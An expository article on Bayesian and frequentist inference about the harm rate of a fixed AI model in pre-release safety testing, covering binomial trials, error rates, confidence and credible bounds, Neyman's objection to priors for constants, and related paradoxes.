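# Bayesian and frequentist inference about the safety properties of a fixed AI model

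## What is being estimated, and the two ways of estimating it

Bayesian and frequentist inference are the two main schools of statistics. Both use data and the same probability calculus to learn about an unknown quantity, but they differ over what a probability can describe. For a frequentist, a probability is how often something happens over repetitions, such as how often a coin lands heads or a test gives the wrong verdict. A Bayesian also uses probability to express how strongly a person should believe a claim, including a claim about a quantity that never varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) calls the frequencies "chances" and the degrees of belief "credences".

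The difference matters for the safety testing of AI models. Before releasing a model, a developer typically tests it with a set of adversarial prompts, scores the responses for harmfulness and publishes the results as evidence that the model is safe enough to use. The model is fixed by then, so the strength of its tendency to produce dangerous output is an unknown constant, which the tester has to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand results. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether such a constant can be given a probability.

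### What is fixed and what is random

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that stay fixed after training unless someone trains the model further. Even with the weights frozen, the response to a given prompt usually varies, because the software draws each piece of text at random from probabilities that the weights determine. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of producing a harmful response, close to zero for most prompts and perhaps quite high for a few. The harm rate, written *p*, is the probability that a frozen model shows the harmful behaviour on one trial drawn from a stated test distribution. It equals the average of the prompts' individual probabilities, weighted by each prompt's chance of being drawn.

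The harm rate *p* depends on five things, which Kaur (2026) lists in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*: the model, the procedure for drawing out harmful behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way of sampling. Changing any of the last four can change *p* even if the model stays the same. For instance, a stricter judge that counts borderline answers as harmful gives the same weights a higher harm rate. Once the tester has specified all five, *p* is a constant, and repeated runs of the test differ only in which prompts are drawn and which responses are sampled.

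Evaluators often conflate these two sources of chance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. It also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their results varied more from question to question.

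In safety testing, this determines what *p* refers to. If a tester runs a fixed list of prompts with random sampling switched off, almost no randomness remains. The count of harmful outputs is then a fact about that list, and the statistical uncertainty concerns only prompts that are not on it. The harm rate *p* is uncertain because it is the rate over the wider test distribution, which may differ from what the model's eventual users ask. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test distribution to deployment, a test with no harmful outputs sets no upper limit on harm in deployment.

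### A rate and a yes-or-no fact

The harm rate measures a propensity, which is how often a model does something under stated conditions without being pushed to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, and the four it measures include risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. The stated conditions are part of the definition. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use the tools they are given in dangerous ways, reports separate scores for tools with harmful names and tools with benign names.

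A capability is a different sort of unknown, because the answer is yes or no. A model has a capability if some way of prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it (training it a little further) gets it to do the task, even if it doesn't do so by default. Testers call the search for such a way elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. This came to light only after the system's release. A model like that could have a harm rate near zero on a test of plainly worded requests and still have the capability. According to the document, tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

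A tester also can't infer much about a model's propensities from its general ability. *PropensityBench* compared its scores with the models' places in a public ranking of general language ability and found the two largely unrelated. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, ranked very high but showed a much lower propensity for dangerous behaviour than most of the models ranked above it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice requires AI providers to consider other sources of risk besides a model's capabilities, including its propensities.

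The two unknowns require different statistics: an estimate and an upper bound for a rate, and a hypothesis test or a probability that the answer is yes for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the model has a capability. Ordinary trials are evidence about a capability only if the tester knows how often they would have revealed it in a model that had it.

### The example: 520 trials, no harmful output

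Take a frozen model and 520 independent trials, none of which ends in a harmful output. The example is Kaur's, and 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of adversarial prompts. One trial here means one prompt drawn afresh from the test distribution, one response, and one verdict of harmful or not harmful. If the harm rate is *p*, the probability of exactly *k* harmful outputs in *n* trials follows the binomial formula:

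$$P(k \mid n, p) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The part after the binomial coefficient is the probability of any particular sequence with *k* harmful and *n − k* harmless outputs, and the coefficient counts those sequences. With no harmful outputs there is only one sequence, and the formula becomes $(1-p)^{520}$. A model with a harm rate of 1 percent would produce no harmful outputs in 520 trials about 0.5 percent of the time, and a model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent would do so 59 percent of the time.

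The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but in real test sets they often aren't. Test writers tend to base their prompts on a modest number of templates, so a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur's illustration uses families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The standard correction then divides the number of prompts by 1.9, so 520 prompts would be equivalent to roughly 274 independent ones.

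The choice of what to count as a trial matters just as much. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so the share of responses that were harmful may differ from the share of prompts that led to harm. Users receive responses, but the card gives only the count of prompts. An expert tester who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. In the example, all 520 trials are independent.

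### What a frequentist does with it

A frequentist chooses a decision rule before the test. For example, the rule might be to pass the model if 520 trials produce no harmful output and to hold it back otherwise. The null hypothesis, which is the default claim that the data may lead the tester to reject, is here that the model is acceptable, with a harm rate of 0.1 percent. The alternative is that the model is dangerous, with a harm rate of 1 percent. Both rates are illustrative.

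Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, which here means holding back an acceptable model. Even a model this good has a 41 percent chance of producing at least one harmful output in 520 trials, and the rule would then hold it back. Keeping the null hypothesis when the alternative is true is a Type II error, which here means falsely certifying the dangerous model. The chance of this is 0.5 percent, so the test's power, the probability that it detects a danger of the stated size if it exists, is 99.5 percent.

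The tester can trade one error against the other. Passing the model with up to one harmful output would cut the Type I error to about 10 percent and raise the Type II error to about 3 percent. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out this theory in the 1920s and 1930s, proved that for a choice between two such hypotheses the best rules depend on the data only through the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. (Some testers make "the model is dangerous" the null hypothesis, so that false certification becomes the Type I error, the one that convention caps at 5 percent. The arithmetic stays the same and the labels change places.)

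After the test, the frequentist can also report a confidence bound, which is the highest harm rate at which a result this clean would still have had a 5 percent probability. In the example, solving $(1-p)^{520} = 0.05$ gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.57 percent. Over repeated use, bounds computed this way lie at or above the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any single bound.

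None of these numbers is a probability that this model is dangerous. A frequentist does not offer one.

### What a Bayesian does with it

A Bayesian does offer one, and has to start with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before seeing the results. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result under each possible value of that quantity, and it comes from the same binomial formula. Combining the prior and the likelihood gives the posterior, which is the distribution after seeing the results.

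With only two hypotheses in play the calculation is easiest in odds. Write $H_1$ for the dangerous model and $H_0$ for the acceptable one. Bayes' theorem then reads:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{data})}{P(H_0 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{data} \mid H_0)}$$

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For 520 clean trials, the likelihood ratio is 0.0054 divided by 0.594, or about 0.009, so the result cuts the odds of danger by a factor of roughly 110. Two rates closer together would give a ratio closer to 1. An evaluator who began at even odds ends with a probability of about 0.9 percent that the model is the dangerous one. An evaluator who began at 99 to 1 in favor of danger ends with a probability of about 47 percent.

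These two people disagree only because their priors differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) credits well-designed experiments with getting people to agree on the likelihoods, so that any remaining dispute over what the results mean comes from their prior beliefs. Critics of the method worry about this dependence on the prior, which here makes the difference between near-certainty that the model is safe and even odds.

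In practice the harm rate could be any number between 0 and 1, so the prior is a curve over that range. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which warns against relying on the central limit theorem (the usual large-sample approximation) in small evaluations, starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. After 520 trials with no harmful output, that prior gives a Beta(1, 521) posterior, with most of its weight close to zero. The Bayesian uses this posterior to find a credible bound, the value below which the harm rate lies with, say, 95 percent posterior probability. This bound is nearly the same as the confidence bound under a uniform prior, but the two may differ more under another prior.

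### Where the two part

Bayesian and frequentist inference share most of their tools. Both use the binomial formula and the likelihood ratio, and both need independent trials from a stated distribution. In practice, evaluators use methods from both. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a frequentist interval for comparing two models on pass-or-fail questions and a Bayesian one for rating scales. It chose both by checking, on simulated evaluations and real data, how often each interval contained the true value and how narrow it was. This is a frequentist standard, and a Bayesian interval can meet it even if nobody believes its prior.

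So the disagreement is about the term $P(H_1)$, not the choice of formula. A Bayesian must assign this probability before the first trial, but Neyman, for one, thought it meaningless to assign a probability to a constant, and the harm rate of the model under test is a constant. Yet a company deciding whether to release the model wants to know about this particular model, while a test's error rates describe how the test performs on models of a given kind. The question is whether the decision to deploy may use a probability assigned to the model's harm rate before testing, or should depend only on the test's error rates.

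## Neyman's objection to probabilities for fixed constants

Neyman published his case against assigning probabilities to fixed constants in 1937, while he was teaching statistics at University College London. It appears in the opening pages of his *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* and explains why he wanted a new method. The paper is best known for its general theory of confidence intervals. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist who was then Britain's leading defender of Bayesian inference, submitted it to the Royal Society for him.

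### The argument of 1937

Neyman began with a definition. Take a set of objects, and suppose that the parts of this set have sizes, or measures, that add up in the ordinary way. The probability that an object in the set has some property is then the size of the part that has it, divided by the size of the whole:

$$P(B) = \frac{m(B)}{m(A)}$$

Here *A* is the whole set, *B* is the part with the property and *m* is the measure. For a fair die, the set has six faces, the measure is a count, and the probability of an even number is 3/6. The objects can also be the possible results of a random experiment, one whose results vary across repetitions under apparently identical conditions. Neyman warned that the definition works only for certain objects and properties.

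Neyman then distinguished random variables, whose values differ from one member of the set to another, from constants, which have the same value for every member. A constant therefore lies between two given limits either for every member or for none, so the probability that it lies there is either 1 or 0.

In the running example, the set contains every possible outcome of a 520-trial test on the frozen model. The number of harmful outputs varies across these outcomes, so it is a random variable. The harm rate *p* is the same in all of them, so the probability that *p* is below 0.5 percent is either 1 or 0, and the tester doesn't know which. Neyman considered keeping such trivial probabilities but decided they were useless, since an equation or inequality expresses the same thing more simply.

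A model's harm rate *p* is itself a probability of a kind that Neyman accepted. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, described how often a loaded die falls on each side as a measurable property of the die, like its size and weight. The harm rate is the same sort of property of a model. But he ruled out assigning a second probability to the value of *p*.

Neyman gave two examples in 1937. The first was the 1000th decimal of pi. Nobody knew its value, since the longest published calculation stopped at 707 places, but it still wasn't a random variable, because its value doesn't depend on the result of any random experiment. The second was the average income of the people living permanently in London in 1935. Neyman thought that asking for the probability that this figure lay between £100 and £300 had no practical meaning. There was only one London in 1935,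 so the answer is 0 or 1, and the way to find out which is to establish the income, however difficult that may be. He held that anyone who calculated a fraction had either made a mistake or was using a different theory of probability, such as Jeffreys's, in which earlier economic knowledge could yield a fraction.

Bayes' theorem needs a prior that spreads probability over several values of the unknown quantity, and under Neyman's definition a constant cannot have such a prior. He accepted the likelihood and the theorem itself, which he called a "theoretically perfect" solution where it applies. But he thought it usable only in quite exceptional cases, because the quantities that statisticians want to estimate are very rarely random variables, and even when one is, its distribution is usually unknown.

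The exceptions are quantities that a known random process produced. If somebody picks a decimal place of pi at random, the digit there is a random variable, and the 1000th decimal is one of its possible values. Neyman thought it might also be possible to model how London's average income fluctuates from year to year, in which case the 1935 figure would be one value of a random variable.

Earlier statisticians had tried to fill the gap by choosing a prior on intuitive grounds, such as treating all values as equally probable. Neyman objected that the result looks like a posterior but doesn't behave like a frequency. The evaluator who starts at even odds ends, after 520 clean trials, with a probability of 0.9 percent that the model is the dangerous one. If she repeated the test on the same model thousands of times and kept only the clean runs, the model would be dangerous in all of them or in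 none of them, so 0.9 percent can't be the frequency with which it is dangerous.

Neyman held the same position forty years later and gave a new example. A government surveys a random sample of farms to estimate some average over all the farms in the country on 1 January 1976. The data vary because a known chance mechanism selects the farms, but no chance mechanism affects the average, which is "just a fixed, but an unknown, number". Neyman also recalled that he had started out as a "quasi-Bayesian", assuming that the unknown had a prior which nobody knew and looking for intervals that would be equally reliable whatever that prior was. He took the priors out after Churchill Eisenhart, who attended his London lectures, remarked that the theory would look nicer without them. So his objection was partly that a prior is unnecessary if a method works equally well under every prior.

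### Other theories of probability

Neyman's argument depends on his definition of probability, which he didn't claim was the only one. In a footnote to *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* he wrote that several theories of probability may be legitimate even though they sometimes contradict one another. He compared them to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, which are both valid although the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees only in Euclidean geometry. He thought the choice between theories was a matter of personal taste in theoretical work, and that convenience and empirical facts also influenced it in applications. He granted that Jeffreys's use of intuitive priors was perfectly justifiable on Jeffreys's theory.

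The argument in Neyman's 1937 paper depends on defining a probability as the relative size of part of a set. Under that definition, a constant has no probability other than 0 or 1. Bayesians reject that definition. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge in the 1920s, Bruno de Finetti in Italy soon afterwards and Leonard Savage in the United States in the 1950s each treated a probability as the strength of a person's belief, as shown by the bets the person is willing to make. They allowed two people with the same information to hold different degrees of belief. Jeffreys also took probability to be a degree of belief, but he thought that the evidence determines the right degree, so two people with the same information ought to agree.

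The case for calling such beliefs probabilities is that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if the frozen model is the dangerous one, with a harm rate of 1 percent, and a second pays $100 if it is the acceptable one, with a rate of 0.1 percent. Many thousands of further trials would settle which it is. An evaluator agrees to buy or sell each ticket at a price she names. If she names $30 and $60, a bookmaker buys both tickets from her for $90. One of them has to pay out, so she owes him $100 and loses $10 either way. If she names $30 and $80, he sells her both for $110, and she gets $100 back and again loses $10. She is safe only if the prices add up to $100, which corresponds to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1.

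A slightly longer version of the argument yields Bayes' theorem. Suppose that she starts at even odds. She should then pay about $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if all 520 trials come back clean, and about 27 cents for one that pays $100 if the trials come back clean and the model is dangerous. Now the bookmaker asks her to price a third ticket. It pays $100 if the model is dangerous, and the seller refunds the price if the trials aren't clean. Bayes' theorem puts its value at 90 cents, which is the posterior of 0.9 percent. She says $10. The bookmaker sells her the refundable ticket for $10, buys the 27-cent ticket from her, and sells her a tenth of the $30 ticket for $3. Her gains and losses are then:

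| Outcome | Refundable ticket | 27-cent ticket | Tenth of the $30 ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials not clean | $0.00 | +$0.27 | −$3.00 | −$2.73 |
| Clean, model dangerous | +$90.00 | −$99.73 | +$7.00 | −$2.73 |
| Clean, model acceptable | −$10.00 | +$0.27 | +$7.00 | −$2.73 |

She loses $2.73 in every case, and only a price of 90 cents would have protected her. The argument needs a claim that is either true or false and a way to settle it, but it doesn't need a set of models from which this one came.

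She can escape by refusing to name a single price. If she will buy the first ticket only at $10 or less and sell it only at $60 or more, and prices the other ticket to match, no bookmaker can trap her. She then has a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

The bigger limitation is that the argument excludes only prices that clash with one another. Beliefs that avoid a certain loss are called coherent, and evaluators with coherent beliefs must update correctly but can start from any of a wide range of odds. They can start at even odds, at 99 to 1 that the model is dangerous, or at a million to one that it isn't. After 520 clean trials, an evaluator who started with the last of these would put the probability of danger at about one in 110 million.

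De Finetti and Savage accepted that. Jeffreys wanted rules that would give everyone with the same information the same prior, and the oldest such rule is to treat every value as equally probable. But the result depends on which quantity the rule is applied to. An example in Neyman's 1937 paper shows this, though he used it to make a different point. He considered the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than a given length. For chords longer than the radius, his formulas give about 87 percent if one picks a direction at random and then a distance from the centre, and about 67 percent if one picks the two end points at random on the circle. Neyman concluded that both answers are correct and that the question was incomplete.

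The same thing happens with harm rates. Two evaluators could each claim to have assumed nothing, yet start out with very different probabilities that the rate is below 0.5 percent. That probability is 0.5 percent for an evaluator who treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally probable, and about 62 percent for one who treats every order of magnitude between one in a million and 1 as equally probable.

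### The set that a frozen model belongs to

The premise that a constant has one value throughout the set is true by definition, but whether a quantity counts as a constant depends on the set. In Neyman's own example, the 1000th decimal of pi is a constant when considered alone, but a value of a random variable once somebody draws digits at random. This raises the question of what larger set a frozen model could belong to.

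Neyman contrasted the farm survey with a case that looks more like model testing, in which a clinic measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients a year. Each patient's true level is a fixed number, and the measurements of it contain errors. Because there are so many patients, he was willing to treat their true levels as values of a random variable, whose distribution would be a proper prior for the next patient. He cautioned that the frequency of high levels may differ between categories of patients, such as coal miners and office workers. He also cautioned that the clinic sees only the measurements, so it has to infer the prior from them. He credited Herbert Robbins with a "brilliant idea", known as empirical Bayes, for doing better in such cases.

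The strictest equivalent for an AI model is the set of models that the same training process could have produced. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so the finished weights are the result of a random experiment, and a chance mechanism does affect *p*. That removes Neyman's first obstacle to using Bayes' theorem. The second remains, because the developer would have to repeat the training many times to find out how much the harm rate varies between runs, which is far too expensive for the largest models. This set also leaves out much of what people worry about. If the training method itself is flawed, every run will produce a dangerous model, and the unknown is again a constant, but a property of the method rather than of one model.

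The other obvious set is the models that a testing body has examined over the years. But a testing body sees far fewer models than a clinic sees patients, and developers keep changing how they build them. The problem of the coal miners is also worse here. Suppose that one in a hundred of a developer's earlier models was dangerous, while half of all models trained with some new technique were. The model under test belongs to both groups. If the tester uses the first group as the prior, the probability that the model is dangerous after 520 clean trials is about one in 11,000. With the second group, it is about one in 110. Both priors are real frequencies in this invented case, and nothing about the model determines which one to use.

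Evaluators can still build useful priors from earlier models if they can defend their choice of group. But Neyman's objection also depends on a choice. He could say that *p* has no probability strictly between 0 and 1 only because he took the possible results of one test on one model as his set, and someone else could reasonably choose a larger set.

### A harm rate as a computable fact

The pi example fits a neural network well because a network's output is the result of arithmetic on its weights and input. If the test distribution is a finite list of prompts and the judge is a computer program, the harm rate can be calculated from the weights. For each prompt, one calculates the probability of every possible response and adds up the probabilities of those the judge marks as harmful. The harm rate is the average of these sums over the prompts.

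With random sampling switched off there is only one response per prompt, and a computer can simply do the whole calculation. With sampling switched on, the calculation is still finite but hopeless. If the model chooses from 100,000 pieces of text at each step and writes up to 500 of them, a single prompt has about $10^{2500}$ possible responses. A developer with the weights on disk therefore has everything that determines *p* and still doesn't know it. Neyman was in the same position with the 1000th decimal. (It is a 9, and any laptop can now find it in a moment.)

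Neyman's conclusion is awkward for Bayesians because it also follows from their definition of probability, not only from his frequentist one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the standard axioms for attaching probabilities to sentences, one of which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. A coherent person who is certain of some facts must therefore be certain of everything those facts imply. The weights, the prompts and the judge's code together imply the value of *p*, so a perfectly coherent Bayesian who knew all three would give the true value probability 1 and every other value probability 0.

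Savage raised the problem himself in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), using the example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted 2012) begins with the same example. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than she stood to win. Giving each digit a probability of one tenth, as almost anyone would advise, is a mistake by the standard of the betting argument. If the digit is 9, a bookmaker who has computed it can charge her $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 7, and she is certain to lose her money.

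Hacking proposed a weaker requirement, that a person's probabilities fit with what she has worked out so far, but not necessarily with every consequence of it. She can then reasonably assign a probability of one tenth to the digit and a spread-out prior to a harm rate that nobody can compute. The drawback is that coherence protects her only against bookmakers who have done no more calculation than she has.

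The example is also a problem for Neyman. If someone in 1937 had offered him an even bet on whether the 1000th decimal was a 7, he would surely have bet against it, but his theory contains no probability that would explain why. The closest it has is the probability for a digit drawn at random from the expansion, and Neyman didn't draw the 1000th place at random. He presumably chose it because 1000 is a round number.

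Someone testing a neural network can get around this by supplying the randomness herself. If she draws her prompts at random, the count of harmful outputs is a random variable even though *p* is a computable constant, and the frequentist error rates for the test are correct. But those error rates apply to the test and don't give the developer a probability for *p* itself, which remains uncomputed.

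The difficulty also depends on what a person knows about the model. An outside tester who can only send prompts and read replies doesn't know the weights, so even an ideal reasoner in her place would be uncertain about *p*. She can therefore hold a spread-out prior without breaking any axiom. The developer has the weights, from which an ideal reasoner could calculate *p*, so the developer's uncertainty falls short of perfect coherence. Nobody can do that calculation, so this is no reason for the developer to give up on priors. But it weakens the claim that rationality alone obliges people to have them.

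### The weaker objection

Within Neyman's theory, giving a constant any probability other than 0 or 1 contradicts the definition of probability. His own footnote is enough to refute the broader claim, which people often think he proved, that such probabilities are meaningless in general. Richard von Mises, who had built a frequentist theory of his own, remarked that the theory has nothing whatever to do with how probable another war between Germany and Liberia is, and Neyman quoted him with some appreciation in 1977. Excluding such questions is a decision about what the theory should cover. An evaluator who would pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the model is dangerous has expressed something definite, and one can work out what follows from it.

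A weaker objection remains, which is that other people have no reason to accept the evaluator's probability, even if it is meaningful. Neyman's second obstacle, that the prior is usually unknown even where one exists, suggests this objection, as does his complaint about priors chosen on intuitive grounds.

Suppose that, before testing, the developer assigns a 1 percent probability to the model being the dangerous one. After 520 clean trials, the developer reports a probability of about one in 11,000. A regulator who started at even odds can fairly answer that the test lowered the odds by a factor of roughly 110, and that the rest of the reduction came from the opinion of a company that wants to sell the model.

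One Bayesian answer is that more testing will bring them together. It will, but it can take many trials. An outside critic who starts at 99 to 1 that the model is dangerous needs 1,016 clean trials in a row to bring that probability below 1 percent, and even the acceptable model has only a 36 percent chance of producing them. If a harmful output occurs along the way, the process can continue, but more trials will be needed. Running this many trials is feasible when each is one prompt and one response, but not when each is a red-team campaign that takes experts several weeks. In that case, the starting opinions will dominate the result.

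De Finetti answered differently, arguing that frequentists achieve neutrality by discarding information. In a passage that Neyman quoted in 1977, de Finetti blamed many weaknesses of the frequentist approach on "the impossibility of utilizing all the information". An evaluator may know that the model's training data included detailed material on weapons, or that its predecessor failed the same test. Neither fact changes the 95 percent bound that she computes from 520 clean trials, though both obviously matter. Neyman responded by describing, with amusement, an exchange in which an authority on subjective statistics declares confidence intervals discredited and a working statistician replies that they meet certain needs of applied work.

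Frequentist testing involves personal judgement too. Neyman said that deciding which of two errors is worse is subjective, and somebody also has to choose the test distribution. But a regulator can read those choices in the test plan and insist on different ones before the first trial. She can do the same with a prior if the developer writes it down in advance and says where it came from. She has reason to accept the posterior if the prior records how often a known process has produced dangerous models, or if it is so pessimistic that even a critic will accept it, but not if it is only what the developer's staff believe. Neyman's solution was to do without the prior and attach the probability to the method of testing.

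## A guarantee about the test and a statement about this model

In Neyman's method, the tester collects the data, calculates two limits by a rule she chose beforehand, and states that the unknown quantity lies between them. The rule must make such statements true in a fixed share of uses, say 95 percent, whatever the value of the unknown quantity. This share is the confidence level. Neyman wrote in his 1937 paper that it is obviously not the probability that the unknown quantity lies between the two particular limits just calculated. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) quotes a blunter passage from 1941, in which he wrote that the user of an interval decides to behave as if the statement were true, and that this involves no belief about the unknown quantity.

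A credible level is a posterior probability, so it applies to the particular limits the tester has calculated. In the running example, the 95 percent confidence bound on the harm rate and the 95 percent credible bound under a uniform prior are both about 0.57 percent. The confidence level means that a tester who applies the rule over her career, to good models and bad ones, will report a bound below the true harm rate at most 5 percent of the time. The credible level means that someone who began with the uniform prior should now be willing to pay up to $95 for a ticket that pays $100 if this model's harm rate is below 0.57 percent.

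People often mistake a confidence level for a credible level. Morey and colleagues found this mistake even in published advice on how to use confidence intervals. In *In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals* (1981), Mayo, a philosopher who defends frequentist methods, attributes it to a common wish for "final precision", the probability that the interval a test has produced is correct. In her account, frequentists provide only "initial precision", the probability before the test that the rule will produce a correct interval, and they consider final precision illegitimate.

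Some frequentists want to say a little more about the single interval. Reid and Cox (2015), in *On some principles of statistical inference*, describe a way to avoid a second kind of probability by treating confidence as calibration. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, goes further and denies that the either-or reading is the only legitimate one. In a separate paper, Lee (2026) treats the 95 percent as a forecast that the interval is correct and scores it the way weather forecasts are scored. If the forecaster must give the same number for every interval, 95 percent gets the best score. But sometimes the data show that one interval is much more likely to be correct than another, and then a single number for all of them is a poor forecast.

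### When the data reveal more than the confidence level

In the standard example, a tester draws two numbers at random from a range of width 1 whose centre is unknown, and reports the interval between them. Each number is equally likely to fall above or below the centre, so the two fall on opposite sides half the time, and the rule has a confidence level of 50 percent.

Now suppose that the two numbers turn out to be 0.6 apart. Neither can be more than 0.5 from the centre, so they can't both be on the same side of it, and the interval certainly contains the centre. If they are close together, the interval probably misses. Write *d* for the distance between them. Their midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere within (1 − *d*)/2 of the centre, and the interval covers the centre if the midpoint is within *d*/2 of it. So:

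$$P(\text{covers} \mid d) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{d}{1-d} & \text{if } d < 0.5 \\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } d \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Morey and colleagues illustrate this with a lost submarine, ten metres long, that releases two bubbles from random points along its length. Rescuers have one chance to drop a line to the hatch in the middle. If the bubbles come up half a metre apart, the interval between them has only about a 5 percent chance of containing the hatch. The interval is narrowest when the bubbles are closest together, so it looks most precise when the rescuers have the least information about where the hatch is.

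The 50 percent figure is still correct as an average. The numbers are more than 0.5 apart a quarter of the time, and the interval then always covers the centre. In the other three quarters of cases, it covers the centre one time in three. Using the formula above instead of always forecasting 50 percent reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.11.

Frequentists can reply by conditioning on the relevant feature of the data, which here is *d*. The distribution of *d* is the same wherever the centre is, so *d* shows how precise the data are but not where the centre lies. Statisticians call such a quantity ancillary. The tester can therefore calculate her error rate over only those repetitions that have the same *d* as hers. The British statistician David Cox thought the case for doing so compelling. He warned that an interval with the correct overall coverage can hide that some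 samples are very informative and others hardly at all (Cox 2006). The shortest interval that covers the centre half the time for every value of *d* is the middle half of the possible values, and a Bayesian with a uniform prior gets the same interval.

Cox's other example is closer to model testing. A coin toss decides whether a scientist measures something with a very good instrument or a very bad one, and he asks why someone who used the good one should care that she might have used the bad one. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether a tester gets the budget for 520 trials or for 52. Averaged over the toss, a model with a harm rate of 1 percent has about a 30 percent chance of producing no harm in any trial. But the relevant figure is 0.5 percent for a tester who has run 520 trials and 59 percent for one who has run 52, so neither would report the average.

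Conditioning can make intervals longer on average, though. Fraser points out that two important early papers, B. L. Welch's in 1939 on decisions and Cox's in 1958 on inference, took opposite views of its merits. In the two-number example, an interval that covers the centre half the time at every *d* has an average length of 0.33. Welch's interval, which runs between the two numbers with impossible values cut off, has the same overall confidence level but an average length of 0.25, so anyone who cares only about long-run performance should prefer it.

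Almudevar (2026), in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, accepts this and argues that the best interval depends on what the rescuers want it for. Rescuers who plan to search the whole interval, and want a 50 percent chance of success with the least searching on average, should search every possible position when the bubbles are more than about 2.9 metres apart and not search at all when they are closer. This rule has a valid 50 percent guarantee, but under it nobody searches for a submarine whose bubbles come up two metres apart. Almudevar calls the result "rather surprising" but holds that its merit is no longer a mathematical question.

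The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld gave an example of 95 percent intervals that are certain to be right. In the example, which Mayo's paper sets out, a single number is drawn at random from between 0 and an unknown upper limit. The standard 95 percent interval for that limit runs from the observed number to twenty times that number, so an observation of 10 gives an interval from 10 to 200. If everyone already knows the limit is at most 15, the interval shrinks to 10 to 15, which contains every value the limit could still have. Any observation of 0.75 or more likewise gives an interval that must contain the limit. Seidenfeld called such intervals trivial and objected to a theory that attaches 95 percent to a statement that is certainly true.

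Mayo replied that the 95 percent still accurately describes the rule, and that Seidenfeld wanted it to describe the interval. She also argued that he had picked the wrong rule, because someone who already knows the upper bound needs only a lower one. The best one-sided rule gives an interval of 10.53 to 15, which isn't trivial. The blog post *Elbar Grease* (2011) adds that a trivial interval may be what one wants to report, as when an experiment turns out to be unable to distinguish between rival theories of gravity.

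The one-sided rule also has a defect, which Mayo mentions in a footnote. If the observation is above 14.25, the rule leaves 15 as the only possible value, although every value between the observation and 15 remains possible. Mayo suggests widening the interval in those cases, which raises the true confidence level above 95 percent by an unknown amount. So a frequentist can repair each faulty interval, but can only tell that it needs repair by looking at what it implies about the case at hand.

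Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, says a similar example is rigged. Two observations each fall one unit above or one unit below an unknown value, with equal probability. If they differ, their average is certainly the unknown value. If they agree, the tester guesses that the value is one unit lower, and is right half the time, so the rule is right 75 percent of the time overall. James Berger and Robert Wolpert, who used the example against frequentists, thought it silly to report 75 percent after seeing which case has occurred. Young, in lecture slides, gives the conditional answer, which is to report 100 percent when the observations differ and 50 percent when they agree. Spanos objects that the unknown value determines which observations are possible, so the data exclude values by logic alone. He also doesn't accept that the 75 percent rule is a proper confidence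 interval.

His objection has some merit for harm rates. Any rate strictly between 0 and 1 can produce any number of harmful outputs in 520 trials, so no such exclusion occurs in the running example. But a similar problem arises in ordinary measurement as soon as the instrument makes mistakes. The physicist Robert Cousins describes an example in *Comments on Methods for Setting Confidence Limits*. The particle-physics experiment Karmen expected 2.8 background events, saw no events of any kind, and got a tighter upper limit than an experiment with no background would have got.

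An AI judge could produce the same effect. Suppose the judge sometimes flags harmless responses, so the tester expects 2.8 false flags in 520 trials, but it flags nothing in the actual test. With 95 percent confidence, the expected number of flags, true and false together, is at most 3.0. Subtracting 2.8 leaves 0.2, so the upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.04 percent. With a perfect judge the bound would be 0.57 percent, so the worse judge makes the model look fifteen times safer. If the tester expected 3.5 false flags, the bound would be below zero.

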